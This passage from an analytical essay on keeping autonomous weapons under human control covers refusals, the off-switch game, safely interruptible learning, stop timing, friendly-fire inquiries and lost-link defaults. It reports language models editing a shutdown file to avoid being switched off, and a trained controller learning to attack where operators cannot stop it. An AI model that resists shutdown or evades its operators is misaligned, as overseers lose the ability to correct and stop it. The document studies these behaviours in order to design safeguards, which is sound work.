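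Earlier proposals, including Arkin's, relied on programmers to translate each legal rule into code. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that current AI models can read laws as written, look up changes and reason about them, and that future ones might consult a lawyer in hard cases. They would also place legal duties on AI agents without making them legal persons. The law may already have room for such a status. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) compares these agents with the entities without legal personality in Spanish law.

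The proposal concerns agents that match human experts at office work, and it fits a small munition badly. A munition's camera might show a truck on a road, but not that the truck is carrying members of parliament or that the president who ordered the attack lost an election last month. The software at headquarters that plans missions and assigns targets might have enough information to detect this. If weapons are to refuse unlawful orders, most of the legal checking has to happen in that software.

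### Who answers for a refusal

A soldier who disobeys an order can explain why to a court martial. American military law generally presumes that an order is lawful, and soldiers disobey at their own risk unless the order is plainly criminal. That risk discourages frivolous refusals, but it doesn't apply to a weapon. If a weapon wrongly refuses to defend a town, neither courts nor voters can hold it accountable.

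A machine's refusal reflects the judgment of whoever wrote its rules or trained it. If that was a supplier, the refusal raises the same complaint the Pentagon made against Anthropic, that a private company is taking a share of command. Rival leaders in a coup tend to claim that the law is on their side, and a weapon that accepts the wrong claim could help the plotters. They might also change the rules in advance so that the loyal army's weapons refuse to fire when the parliament needs defending.

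Several writers think the problem of responsibility is solvable. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for what a fully autonomous weapon does, but Simpson and Müller reply that the ordinary ways of assigning responsibility also work for killer robots. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose registering every AI agent, including autonomous weapons, to an identified legal person, so that the law can trace that person's authority over it. These proposals help a court decide afterwards who should answer for a refusal, but they do less for the people in the town, who need someone to correct the mistake during the attack.

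Dividing command among people avoids much of this difficulty. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armed forces buy such systems from several suppliers. A country could, for example, build its munitions to refuse targets on its own territory unless three of five office-holders from the government, parliament and courts approve.

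A quorum of this kind can be both safer and more reliable than a single commander. Suppose each office-holder has a 20% chance of approving an unlawful order and a 90% chance of approving a sound one in time. If they decide independently, at least three of the five will approve an unlawful order about 6% of the time, and a sound one in time about 99% of the time. Requiring both of two people to agree, as in Bosnia, would lower the approval rate for sound orders to 81%.

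But the office-holders may not be independent, especially if the president appoints them all. They would also be too slow to approve each shot during an invasion, when an army has to fight on its own soil. They could instead approve firing across a whole region for a few weeks, and then vote again.

Under this arrangement the munition still refuses some orders, but only when its target is in a protected area and the approvals are missing. A simple program can check both facts, and the humans who withheld their approval can answer for the result. This is a better basis for refusal than legal reasoning on board the weapon. Legal software at headquarters could still be useful if limited to pausing a suspicious order and sending it to a second officer, but it should never be able to start an attack.

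### The off-switch game

A mistaken refusal to fire usually leaves time for another decision, but a refusal to stop may not. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, warn that AI weapons may resist being shut down, and imagine a unit with orders to "defend at all costs" that disregards a recall because it conflicts with the unit's objective. They offer no experiments, and a simple mistake in the precedence rules could produce the same behaviour. But there is a theoretical reason for concern, because a machine can't complete its task once it is switched off.

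Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, analysed that incentive in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot is considering an action but doesn't know how good the result would be for the human it serves. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

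- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a human who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one.

Now suppose the human errs with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. The good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and the bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e* = 6 − 14*e*. This is more than 0 as long as *e* is below 6/14, or about 0.43, so deferring is still the robot's best option when the human is wrong four times in ten.

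The result depends heavily on the robot's doubt about the action. With the same payoffs, a more confident robot has less reason to defer.

| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring | Deferring is best while *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 0.43 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 0.18 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 0.02 |

A robot that is 99% sure it is right should ignore any human who errs more than about once in 50 decisions. That may be sensible if its estimate is right, but a munition can be 99% sure that a bus is a military truck because its training pictures included no such buses. It would then resist the operator just when a stop was most needed. Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, showed in 2018 that a machine's incentive to defer can disappear when programmers give it mistaken assumptions about what people value.

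A weapon should therefore never calculate whether a stop is worthwhile. The game is more useful as a warning that a machine won't necessarily obey a stop just because its goal is to serve the operator or because it is good at its task.

### Learning from interruptions

A program can also learn to avoid stops even if nothing in it represents a stop. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Suppose engineers train the munition's controller in a simulator and award 10 points for every truck it hits. A simulated operator breaks off half of the dives over open ground, but none behind a ridge, where the radio doesn't work. If a broken-off dive counts as zero points in training, dives over open ground will average 5 points and dives behind the ridge 10, so the controller will learn to attack behind the ridge, where the operator can't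 stop it.

In 2023 Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel, told a London conference about a more violent version of this fault, in which a simulated drone attacked its operator for withholding permission to fire. He later said that he had misspoken and that the simulation was only a thought experiment.

Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University proposed a remedy in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). The program should learn the value of each action as if nobody would ever interrupt it. Whether it does so depends on the details of the learning rule. After each step, two common methods move their estimate of an action's value towards different targets:

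- Sarsa uses *r* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′).
- Q-learning uses *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, ·).

Here *r* is the reward the program has just received, *s*′ is the situation it is now in, *a*′ is the action it takes next, and *Q* is its current estimate of an action's value. The number *γ*, at most 1, sets the weight of later rewards. If the operator forces the munition to pull up, then *a*′ is the pull-up, which earns nothing, and Sarsa lowers its estimate for diving over open ground. Q-learning instead uses the best available action, which was to continue the dive, so its estimate stays at 10 if *γ* is 1. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, and they modified Sarsa to make it safely interruptible too. The program still needs enough uninterrupted practice to learn the task, so the trainers can't stop every dive from the beginning.

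A safely interruptible controller does not learn from being interrupted, even when it should. If the operator breaks off a dive because of a family car, the engineers have to teach the controller separately that the dive was a mistake, for instance by lowering the reward for any dive near a civilian vehicle. The proof also covers only what a program learns from being interrupted, so a program that can reason about its off switch and tamper with it needs other precautions.

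### Language models that resisted shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in California, tested whether language models would interfere with a shutdown. Each model worked through a series of simple mathematics problems on a computer it could control by typing commands. Partway through, a message warned that asking for another problem would shut down the computer. The model could accept this and leave the work unfinished, or find and edit the shutdown program's file.

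OpenAI's o3 model prevented its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow itself to be shut down, it still prevented the shutdown in 7 of 100. In a later, larger series, some models interfered in up to 97% of runs under certain wordings. In 2026 Palisade put a language model in charge of a robot dog with a physical shutdown button. The model interfered with the shutdown in 3 of 10 runs with the real robot and in about half of the simulated runs.

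Researchers disagree about why the models resisted shutdown. Palisade considers the results worrying because nobody had told the models to protect themselves, and suggests that training may have rewarded them for getting around obstacles. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the instructions were ambiguous because they told the models both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the two researchers stated that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade replied that some models still interfered under clearer instructions, though often less frequently.

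Rajamanoharan and Nanda make a good case that these results don't show a survival instinct. Their explanation, ambiguous instructions, is less reassuring for weapons because soldiers also give ambiguous orders. A commander may tell the munition to destroy a convoy before dark, and the safety officer may then order a stop without mentioning the convoy. A weapon that ignored 7 stops in 100 would be unacceptable whatever the reason. The Google DeepMind test suggests that a clear rule about which order takes precedence can prevent many of these failures, at least in the models tested.

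### A stop outside the learned program

Few of these findings apply directly to weapons now in service. Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx rely mainly on hand-written code. Many newer drones use neural networks to recognise and track targets, but such a network only labels parts of an image. It has no information about its off switch and cannot edit files, although an ordinary fault could still prevent a stop from working.

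Armed forces have not disclosed any weapon in service that a language model steers, but development is moving in that direction. In early 2026 the American company Scout AI demonstrated a system in which language models planned and carried out a drone attack on a truck. In 2023, programs trained by reinforcement learning flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, in mock dogfights against a crewed fighter. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could take over.

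The most useful precaution is to keep the stop outside the learned program, as the safety pilots illustrate. In Palisade's first experiment, the shutdown depended on a file that the model could rewrite. The imaginary munition could instead have a separate receiver and a small processor for stops. When it received a valid stop, the processor would disconnect the warhead's firing circuit and switch the steering to a simple autopilot, which would pull the munition out of its dive. The learned program could send the processor a request to attack, but could not change the processor's software or cut its power. The stop would then work even if the learned program had an incentive to resist it.

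This is the same separation that makes a safety monitor useful, except that a human triggers the change of control. Test ranges go further with independent destruct systems, which can destroy a vehicle even after its main computer has failed.

A stop that runs on a separate processor can still fail if the operator sees no reason to use it. The learned program decides where the munition flies and may also process the video the operator sees. If it drops part of the picture to save radio capacity, a family car may never appear on the screen. The program may also fly the munition behind a ridge, where a stop signal can't reach it. The operator should therefore receive some video directly from the camera, and the separate processor should measure the radio signal's strength itself before it allows a dive.

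## Checking that a stop can come in time and that people will order it

A stop that the learned program cannot block is still useless if it reaches the munition too late or nobody orders it. Designers can check the timing with simple arithmetic. It is harder to predict whether people will order the stop, and the best evidence comes from experiments and from inquiries into mistaken shootings.

### A time budget for one dive

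Suppose the imaginary munition starts its dive 1,000 metres from the truck, twice as far as in the first example. At 50 metres a second, the dive lasts 20 seconds. A family car is in view from the start, and this time the operator must consult the commander before stopping the attack. All the figures are illustrative.

| Step | Seconds it takes | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| Video reaches the operator | 1 | 19 |
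| Operator notices the car | 5 | 14 |
| Operator consults the commander | 10 | 4 |
| Stop travels to the munition | 1 | 3 |
| Munition pulls out of the dive | 2 | 1 |

The stop works with one second to spare. If the commander also has to ask headquarters, and that takes another ten seconds, the stop arrives seven seconds after the munition hits the truck. If the operator may order the stop alone, 11 seconds are left, so the family would survive even if the car came into view more than halfway through the dive.

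A budget based on average times is too optimistic, because a commander who usually answers in ten seconds will sometimes take twenty. Suppose the time for the whole chain is normally distributed, with a mean of 19 seconds and a standard deviation of 4 seconds. About four stops in ten would come too late. For 95% of them to come in time, the dive would have to last nearly 26 seconds. Designers should measure the slow cases in exercises and budget for those.

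In air and missile defence, crews have had between a few seconds and a few minutes to decide whether to fire. Fortune (2024) reported that Houthi fire in the Red Sea had left American sailors "just seconds" to decide. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, a senior US commander in the region, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in February 2024 that a Houthi ballistic missile could reach a ship in about 75 seconds, and that a captain had roughly 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot. A ten-second call to a superior would use up most or all of that time. In 1988, the captain of the *Vincennes* had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of an approaching aircraft and deciding to fire, and he still shot down an airliner.

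In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover urgent defensive systems. The group argues that people supervising a weapon rubber-stamp its decisions when they have no time to think. That is a good reason for a legal minimum, but the imaginary operator needs five seconds just to notice the car. Congress would do better to require a complete time budget for each weapon, with proof that a stop can get through in time.

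### How many weapons one person can watch

The budget also assumes that the operator is looking at the right screen when the dive begins. Someone supervising several munitions may be busy with another one. If *N* weapons each raise an alert every *T* seconds, and each alert takes *h* seconds to handle, the alerts fill this share of the operator's time:

*ρ* = *Nh*/*T*

If each of 10 weapons sends an alert every 5 minutes, and each alert takes 20 seconds to handle, *ρ* is 10 × 20/300, or 67%. With 20 weapons, *ρ* is 133%, which nobody can manage.

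With ten weapons, a third of the operator's time is free, but alerts arrive at uneven intervals, so some still have to wait while the operator deals with others. If alerts arrive at random and the operator takes them in order, the average wait is *ρh*/(2(1 − *ρ*)) seconds.

| Weapons | Share of the operator's time | Average wait before the operator looks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 5 seconds |
| 10 | 67% | 20 seconds |
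| 12 | 80% | 40 seconds |
| 14 | 93% | 140 seconds |
| 20 | 133% | Grows without limit |

With ten munitions, the average wait is as long as the whole dive. In combat the wait would probably be longer, because alerts tend to arrive together. If all ten munitions detect the same convoy at once, the operator reaches the last alert after three minutes.

Twenty weapons raise four alerts a minute, but the operator can handle only three. The weapon that raised the fourth alert may lose its target while waiting for approval under control by consent, but under control by veto it attacks without the operator having checked it.

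### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Even operators who have time to check a target may let a mistaken attack go ahead. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. Its identification equipment, which answers a coded radio query to show that an aircraft is friendly, had failed, probably because it lost power. According to FlightGlobal (2004), it seemed to the crew to be working normally. The Tornado descended steeply towards the battery, and the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The soldiers saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them, queried it, got no answer and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

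According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, the soldiers had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so they did not wait. The board of inquiry also criticised the rules that allowed the crew to fire and the computer's criteria for recognising missiles, which were too broad for the threat from Iraq.

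Battalion headquarters might have stopped the shot, but the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery, which left them with a poorer picture of the aircraft around them. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that the American inquiry found no negligence because the soldiers had followed their procedures, which, if true, means the procedures were at fault.

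On 2 April a second level of control failed to prevent a mistaken attack. Two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq when a Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile and notified its coordination centre. The centre made the same mistake, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database on the official summary. The Patriots destroyed the jet and killed its pilot.

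Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that nobody at the battery pressed a button to fire. The centre ordered the crew to bring its launchers from standby to ready while the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready. On this account, the people involved had not realised that control by veto was in force, and an order that sounded like a precaution in effect gave the system permission to attack.

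The number of friendly aircraft made mistakes much more likely. The Defense Science Board's *Patriot System Performance* (2005), a review by a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. The Patriots wrongly shot down only about one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties, but two of the 11 targets that American batteries fired on in the campaign, or 18%, were friendly. When friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy targets, a weapon can identify nearly everything it sees correctly and still direct a large share of its attacks at friendly aircraft.

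Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, blames decisions that the Army and its suppliers had made years earlier. MANPRINT is the Army's programme for designing equipment around the people who use it. As engineers automated more of the Patriot, its crews changed from operators into supervisors, but their training still consisted largely of routine drills. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. Tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not include this information. Hawley calls the result automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on a machine that leads people to accept its recommendations without checking them.

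The term fits, but it can make the crews sound careless. They had been taught to trust the machine, and nobody had told them when it was likely to be wrong. An officer who had one minute to decide, saw a missile symbol on the screen and got no answer from the aircraft had little reason to hold fire.

There is also a case for automation. The Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so. The Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system, but recommended more operator control for the conditions that Patriot crews had met in Iraq. A commander who expects a few missiles among thousands of friendly aircraft should therefore choose consent mode and keep veto mode for a mass attack. Any change of mode must be obvious to the whole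 crew, as the F/A-18 case shows.

### The Gettysburg and the missing cease-fire

Early on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the carrier's group. The cruiser's captain decided to shoot, so having a human in the loop did not prevent the ship from firing on friendly aircraft.

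The conditions for the mistake had built up over hours. The carrier's aircraft had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had responded with missiles and drones sooner than expected. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the *Gettysburg* had taken no part in planning the strikes and that its crew did not understand when the jets would return. When the jets came back, the crew were changing shifts, and a helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage. The ship's identification system and the radar on the aircraft that watched over the group were both faulty. The jets appeared on the screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship missiles.

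Several people might have prevented the shots or limited the damage. The table draws on that account and two other reports on the Navy's investigation, Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

| Who | What they saw or believed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| The *Gettysburg*'s watch team | Unknown contacts, with no warning that the identification system had failed | Identified the jets as missiles, and did not help the captain correct the mistake |
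| The *Gettysburg*'s captain | A continuing attack, when observers aboard believed all friendly aircraft had landed | Decided to fire |
| The carrier group's battle watch captain, the duty officer | Reports of an engagement, followed by signs that the targets were friendly | Ordered no cease-fire for almost five minutes |
| The first jet's crew | A missile that climbed and then turned towards them | Ejected just before it hit |
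| The second jet's crew | The first jet exploding, then a missile turning towards them | Accelerated, and landed safely |

The group's military lawyer was the first on its staff to notice something wrong, when friendly markings appeared on a track the crew had labelled as a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The ship fired both missiles within about a minute, so a stop at the first sign of trouble would have had to come very quickly to prevent the second launch. It could still have protected the third jet, which the crew had also targeted but did not fire on. Nobody with the authority to stop the shooting did so until the danger was over.

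Reports disagree about the second missile. Associated Press' *Takeaways from the Navy’s investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* (2025) reported that the ship stopped it shortly before impact, while The Washington Times (2025) reported that the missile deactivated. The jet's crew told investigators that the missile's motor burned out and that it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them before exploding in the water. If the ship did stop the missile, a stop worked even after launch. Nothing in the crew's account suggests that it did, so the case is weak evidence that late stops can succeed.

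Kevin Eyer, a retired officer who commanded three cruisers of the same kind, thinks more people knew the jet was friendly. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, written before the Navy released its findings, Eyer says one operator on the *Gettysburg* received a valid friendly reply from the jet. Another recognised its radar signal but reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer. By his account, someone on the carrier also announced over the air-defence radio that the jet was friendly, but did not repeat it forcefully enough for anyone to act. Eyer gives few sources, so these details are less certain than the Navy's findings. They fit the official conclusion, which U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarises as partly a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser".

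The investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", and also blamed the crew's training and reliance on technology. The *Gettysburg*'s crew over-trusted its equipment in a different way from the Patriot crews. The Patriot's computer wrongly identified a missile, whereas the *Gettysburg*'s screens showed unknown contacts. Her crew assumed that the identification system was working, so they took the lack of a friendly reply as a sign of an enemy.

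Both cases also show that asking for a human decision is not enough. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, found that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. CNA concludes that the debate over autonomous weapons focuses too much on the person who pulls the trigger and too little on earlier decisions. The evidence supports doing more work before an attack, but not removing the final check, because an operator who sees a family car arrive has information that nobody had at the planning stage.

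### Experiments on consent, veto and trust

Accident inquiries cover only the cases that went wrong. Experiments can show how often people catch a machine's mistakes, although they usually involve volunteers who face no danger.

In a 2002 study, Heath Ruff and colleagues compared consent, veto and fully manual control. Twelve people each supervised one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets. The decision aid was always right for half of them and right 95% of the time for the other half. People performed better in several respects with consent than with veto or manual control. With only 12 people and at most four drones each, the study can't show how large the advantage is or whether it would last with 20 drones.

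Consent also fails when people agree without understanding what they are agreeing to. In 2001 Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter published a study in which 30 Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents. Every descent contained a conflict, either between the goals in an air traffic control instruction or in how the autopilot proposed to carry it out. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the autopilot go ahead, especially when they were short of time. They were most likely to miss it when the autopilot did more than they expected. An approval screen for the imaginary munition should therefore show exactly what the operator is permitting, including the vehicle, the area and the expiry time.

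In a 1999 experiment on overreliance on machines, Linda Skitka and colleagues asked 80 students to monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some also had a computer that warned them of problems and was usually right. When it failed to warn them, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When it recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, they followed it about 65% of the time. Missing a problem is the more dangerous mistake under control by veto, because the weapon attacks if nobody notices the problem, while following a wrong recommendation is more dangerous under consent.

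Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, tested AI advice on military decisions in two experiments, published in 2024, with 558 people in total. Participants imagined that they were controlling an armed drone and saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked as an enemy or a civilian. They then had to recall how one of the pictures had been marked and decide whether to fire. A robot gave its opinion, which was in fact random, and participants could change their minds. When the robot disagreed with them, they changed their minds in about six cases in ten in the first experiment and two in three in the second. Their accuracy fell from around 70% to around 50%.

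These are large effects, but the participants were not necessarily foolish. Someone who is 70% accurate and believes that the robot is 90% accurate should accept its answer when they disagree. If their errors are independent, the robot will be right in 79% of those cases:

(0.9 × 0.3)/(0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79

The mistake was to trust the robot without evidence that it was accurate. An army can prevent this by telling operators how often and in what circumstances the machine is wrong, which the Patriot crews never learned.

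The former Pentagon official Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger experiment, also published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answers. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little more knowledge relied on it too heavily, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course might therefore make operators trust AI more without making them better at spotting its errors. The participants were members of the public, and trained soldiers may behave differently.

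### When people override a correct machine

People also reject good advice. In three experiments published in 2002, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues asked about 275 students to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs. The students tended to rely on their own judgment even when an automated aid performed better. They were also more likely to disregard the aid than a human partner, although they had said beforehand that they expected the machine to do better. The researchers' explanation was that people expect automation to be perfect, so they lose more trust in a machine than in a person after the same error.

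Overriding a machine can also be deadly when the machine is right. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in Germany. The crew of a Russian airliner obeyed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of a collision-avoidance program's instruction to climb. The crew of the other aircraft, a cargo jet, followed the program's instruction to descend. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people aboard. The Russian crew's manuals did not make clear which instruction took precedence.

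An armed force therefore needs operators who can tell when the machine is likely to be wrong. Simply telling them to trust it less would produce more wrongful stops as well as more justified ones.

### Ways to improve the odds

The table of rights already lets the operator order a stop without asking anyone, which is the easiest way to gain time. It saves ten seconds in the budget for the imaginary munition, more than any likely improvement to the radio or the airframe. It also causes more wrongful stops, but these matter less if each stop covers only one target. For a ship like the *Gettysburg*, the people watching the screens and the duty officer on the carrier could each have a button that blocks a shot at one track, so they would no longer need to make themselves heard on a crowded radio circuit. But a mistaken press could let a real missile through, so the captain would need a quick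 way to see who had objected and why.

Commanders can also slow the attack down. If the munition dives at 40 metres a second instead of 50, the dive takes 25 seconds, and six seconds are left instead of one, provided the other delays stay the same. But the slower dive also gives the truck more time to drive away and nearby soldiers more time to shoot the munition down. An air defence crew could wait to fire until the last moment an interceptor would still work, which might have saved the Tornado. Waiting that long usually leaves no time for a second shot if the first one misses.

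Some of the checking can happen before the attack begins. From 2009, international forces in Afghanistan made more effort to learn the normal patterns of civilian life in an area before planning an operation there. CNA found that this and related changes reduced civilian casualties without apparently making the missions less effective. A commander could do the same for the bridge where the trucks are parked, for example by learning when the school bus crosses it. This takes surveillance aircraft and analysts away from other work, and it helps little against a target that appears without warning.

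Giving each operator five munitions instead of ten cuts the average wait for attention from 20 seconds to 5, but doubles the number of operators. Armies buy autonomous weapons partly to need fewer people, so commanders will be tempted to assign each operator more munitions again. Designers can instead make the munitions raise fewer alerts, but then the software determines which doubtful cases no human sees.

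Better displays would have helped in most of these accidents. The *Gettysburg*'s watch team needed a clear warning that the identification system had failed, and the Patriot crews needed to see why the computer had classified an aircraft as a missile. The imaginary operator needs a countdown to the last moment a stop will work. These changes are expensive on a complicated system. The War Zone reports that the Navy has spent more than $55 million since the shooting correcting deficiencies in the Aegis weapon system. Operators must also divide their attention among more warnings, so designers should test displays with tired crews handling several alerts at once.

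Training takes time that busy forces seldom have. The *Truman*'s group had planned ten days of exercises together, but a shortage of refuelling ships cut this to two. In the 45 days before the shooting, the *Gettysburg* spent only seven with the group. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to practise on confusing scenarios that included surprises. Airports already insert images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert and measure how many they catch. Simulators could likewise show weapon crews false classifications. Instructors should mix these with plenty of correct ones, or crews will learn to stop everything.

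## Choosing what the weapon does when commands cannot reach it

A crew can't stop a munition that has lost its radio link, because it can no longer receive commands. An enemy jammer, a ridge, distance or a dead battery at the control station can break the link, and the weapon usually can't identify the cause. Designers therefore have to choose in advance how the weapon will behave when the link is lost, and an enemy who learns what they chose can trigger that behaviour with a jammer.

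### Six defaults

Some weapons in the table never had a link, and follow the default from launch or when they find no target.

| Default | Best argument for it | What a jammer gains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Jamming doesn't save the target | Nobody can call off a mistaken attack | Harpy, an Israeli munition that hunts radars |
| Finish only an approved target | A human chose the target, and late jamming doesn't save it | Safety for every target that nobody has approved yet | Early Switchblade 600s |
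| Circle and wait | Contact may return within seconds | Time to shoot the weapon down, or to hold it there until its fuel runs out | Large American drones such as the Reaper, for a set period |
| Return | The attack ends and the army keeps the weapon | A cheap way to send weapons home, and perhaps a trail to the launch site | The same drones, after waiting |
| Disarm | A stray weapon can't explode later | An intact weapon to study and copy | Some naval mines |
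| Self-destruct | The enemy captures nothing useful | The loss of an expensive weapon, and debris on whoever is below | The small warheads of the American anti-vehicle bomb, if they find no vehicle |

The first two defaults keep the weapon useful under jamming, but nobody can stop the attack. The other four end the attack, so the enemy can stop it with a jammer on the truck's roof.

A popular compromise is to let the weapon finish attacking a target that has already been approved. Just Security reports that the Switchblade could pursue a selected target after its data link failed. Disarming the weapon has the oldest legal backing. A 1907 Hague convention requires unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control.

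A default can also fail. In September 2009 a Reaper's crew lost control of it, and an American fighter shot it down as it was about to leave Afghan airspace. Two years later Iran captured an American stealth drone. An Iranian engineer told *The Christian Science Monitor* that Iran had jammed the drone's link, which made it head home, and then fed it false satellite navigation data so that it landed in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction.

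Designers can combine defaults. While the imaginary munition is searching, it could circle for a minute, fly back along its route and, if its battery runs low, disarm and come down in an empty field that the commander chose before launch. Once it is diving, it only has time to finish the attack or break it off.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they would not select and engage targets that an operator had not already selected. They could still finish an approved attack.

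The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the earlier version, omits that sentence. Much of the rule survives indirectly, because a semi-autonomous weapon should still attack only what an operator has selected. A lost-link mode in which the weapon chose its own targets would be an autonomous mode. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, a commentary on the new text, notes that a weapon with such a mode needs senior review unless one of the directive's exemptions applies. Commanders may not add the mode in the field without the same approval. Drone designers can no longer read the lost-link rule in the directive itself, but the practical change is probably small, since senior officials could approve autonomous weapons under both versions.

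The 2023 text is stricter on autonomous weapons in one respect, because it limits the area of an engagement as well as its duration, which was all the 2012 version limited. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". An autonomous weapon may therefore keep operating without a link, but only within those limits.

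The category of operator-supervised weapons is harder to apply. Operators of such a weapon must be able to end an attack even when the weapon fails, and the directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Taken literally, the directive excludes a weapon that keeps attacking while jammed from the category unless someone can switch it off by hand.

The 2023 text makes that less likely. According to Scharre, the old version exempted supervised defensive weapons from senior review only if people were stationed alongside them, where they could physically shut the weapons down. The new version also exempts weapons that are located elsewhere and defend a base over a network. If the network fails, there may be nobody near the weapon to shut it down.

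When the White House ordered another revision in June 2026, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth to defend the existing safeguards, including the limits on area and the ability to terminate. He warned that adversaries might deliberately cause accidents with hastily fielded American weapons to make host countries close their bases or airspace to US forces. Jamming a weapon that continues its mission without communications would be one way to cause such an accident. The Pentagon could reduce that risk by restoring the 2012 sentence and requiring a default response to lost communications for autonomous weapons.

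### Heartbeats

Designers can also build the lost-link rule into the permission to attack. The control station sends the munition a short signal, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, and the permission lapses if none arrives for *T* seconds, whether the cause is a jammer, a ridge or the operator's death. The JAUS timer, which ends a station's control unless the station renews its request, works the same way.

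Choosing *T* is difficult. Suppose the imaginary munition's dive lasts 20 seconds and pulling out takes 2 seconds, so it must start pulling out by second 18. If the link fails permanently *u* seconds into the dive, the permission lapses at second *u* + *T*, and the munition pulls out in time only if *u* is at most 18 − *T*. Suppose also that the lengths of brief interruptions are exponentially distributed with a mean of 3 seconds, so a share e^(−*T*/3) of them last longer than *T*.

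| *T* in seconds | Brief interruptions that cancel the permission | When the link must fail for the munition to break off |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | In the first 16 seconds |
| 5 | 19% | In the first 13 seconds |
| 10 | 4% | In the first 8 seconds |
| 15 | 0.7% | In the first 3 seconds |

If the munition disarms after two seconds without contact, half of all brief interruptions will disarm it. If it waits 15 seconds, hardly any will, but an attack that the commander has tried to cancel will usually continue to the end.

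To choose between these, someone has to compare the two kinds of harm. Suppose that 30 dives in every 100 suffer a brief interruption. In one more, the link fails for good at a random moment in the first 18 seconds, and somebody then wants to cancel the attack. Count each needlessly abandoned attack as a cost of 1, and each cancelled attack that goes ahead anyway as a cost of *L*. The expected cost per 100 dives is

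*C*(*T*) = 30e^(−*T*/3) + *LT*/18

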